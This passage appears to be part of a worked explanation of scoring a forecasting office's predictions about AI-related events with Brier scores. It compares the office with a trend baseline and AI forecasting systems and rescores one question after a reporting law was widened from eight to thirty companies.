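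| The cost of matching January's best test score falls to a hundredth by 31 December | Standards institute | 20% | 20% | 30% | No |
| Brier score | | 0.188 | 0.280 | 0.200 | |

The office's squared gaps are 0.01, 0.36, 0.04, 0.49 and 0.04, which average 0.188. Its skill is 0.33 against the trend and 0.06 against the AI systems. The trend did worse than a constant 50% forecast because it twice put 80% on the wrong outcome.

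The office's better score doesn't show that it forecasts better than the AI systems, because the result depends on one event. If no company had reported an incident, the AI systems would have scored better, with 0.080 to the office's 0.108. If the differences between their scores on each question stayed about as variable as they are here, the office would need roughly 260 questions to distinguish a gap this small from chance. That would take about four years at 65 questions a year, but about 50 years for an office that publishes only five headline forecasts a year.

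Now for the second scoring. The office had assumed that the reporting law would cover eight companies. If each had the same chance of an incident, and the chances were independent, a 30% chance for eight companies works out at about 4.4% each. In March parliament extended the law to thirty companies, and the same calculation gives:

1 − (1 − 0.3)^(30/8) = 0.74

Replacing 30% with 74% cuts the squared gap for the incident from 0.49 to 0.07, and the office's Brier score from 0.188 to 0.104. Most of the error on that question came from misjudging parliament, and the office's model of incidents may have been sound. But no assumption behind the forecast about firms had failed, so the office should look for the problem in its model of how businesses adopt AI.

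If the office had also given a probability that parliament would extend the law, say 40%, its forecast would have been 0.6 × 30% + 0.4 × 74%, or about 48%. That would have scored 0.27 on the incident question instead of 0.49, and the office would have warned ministers that the answer depended on a vote.
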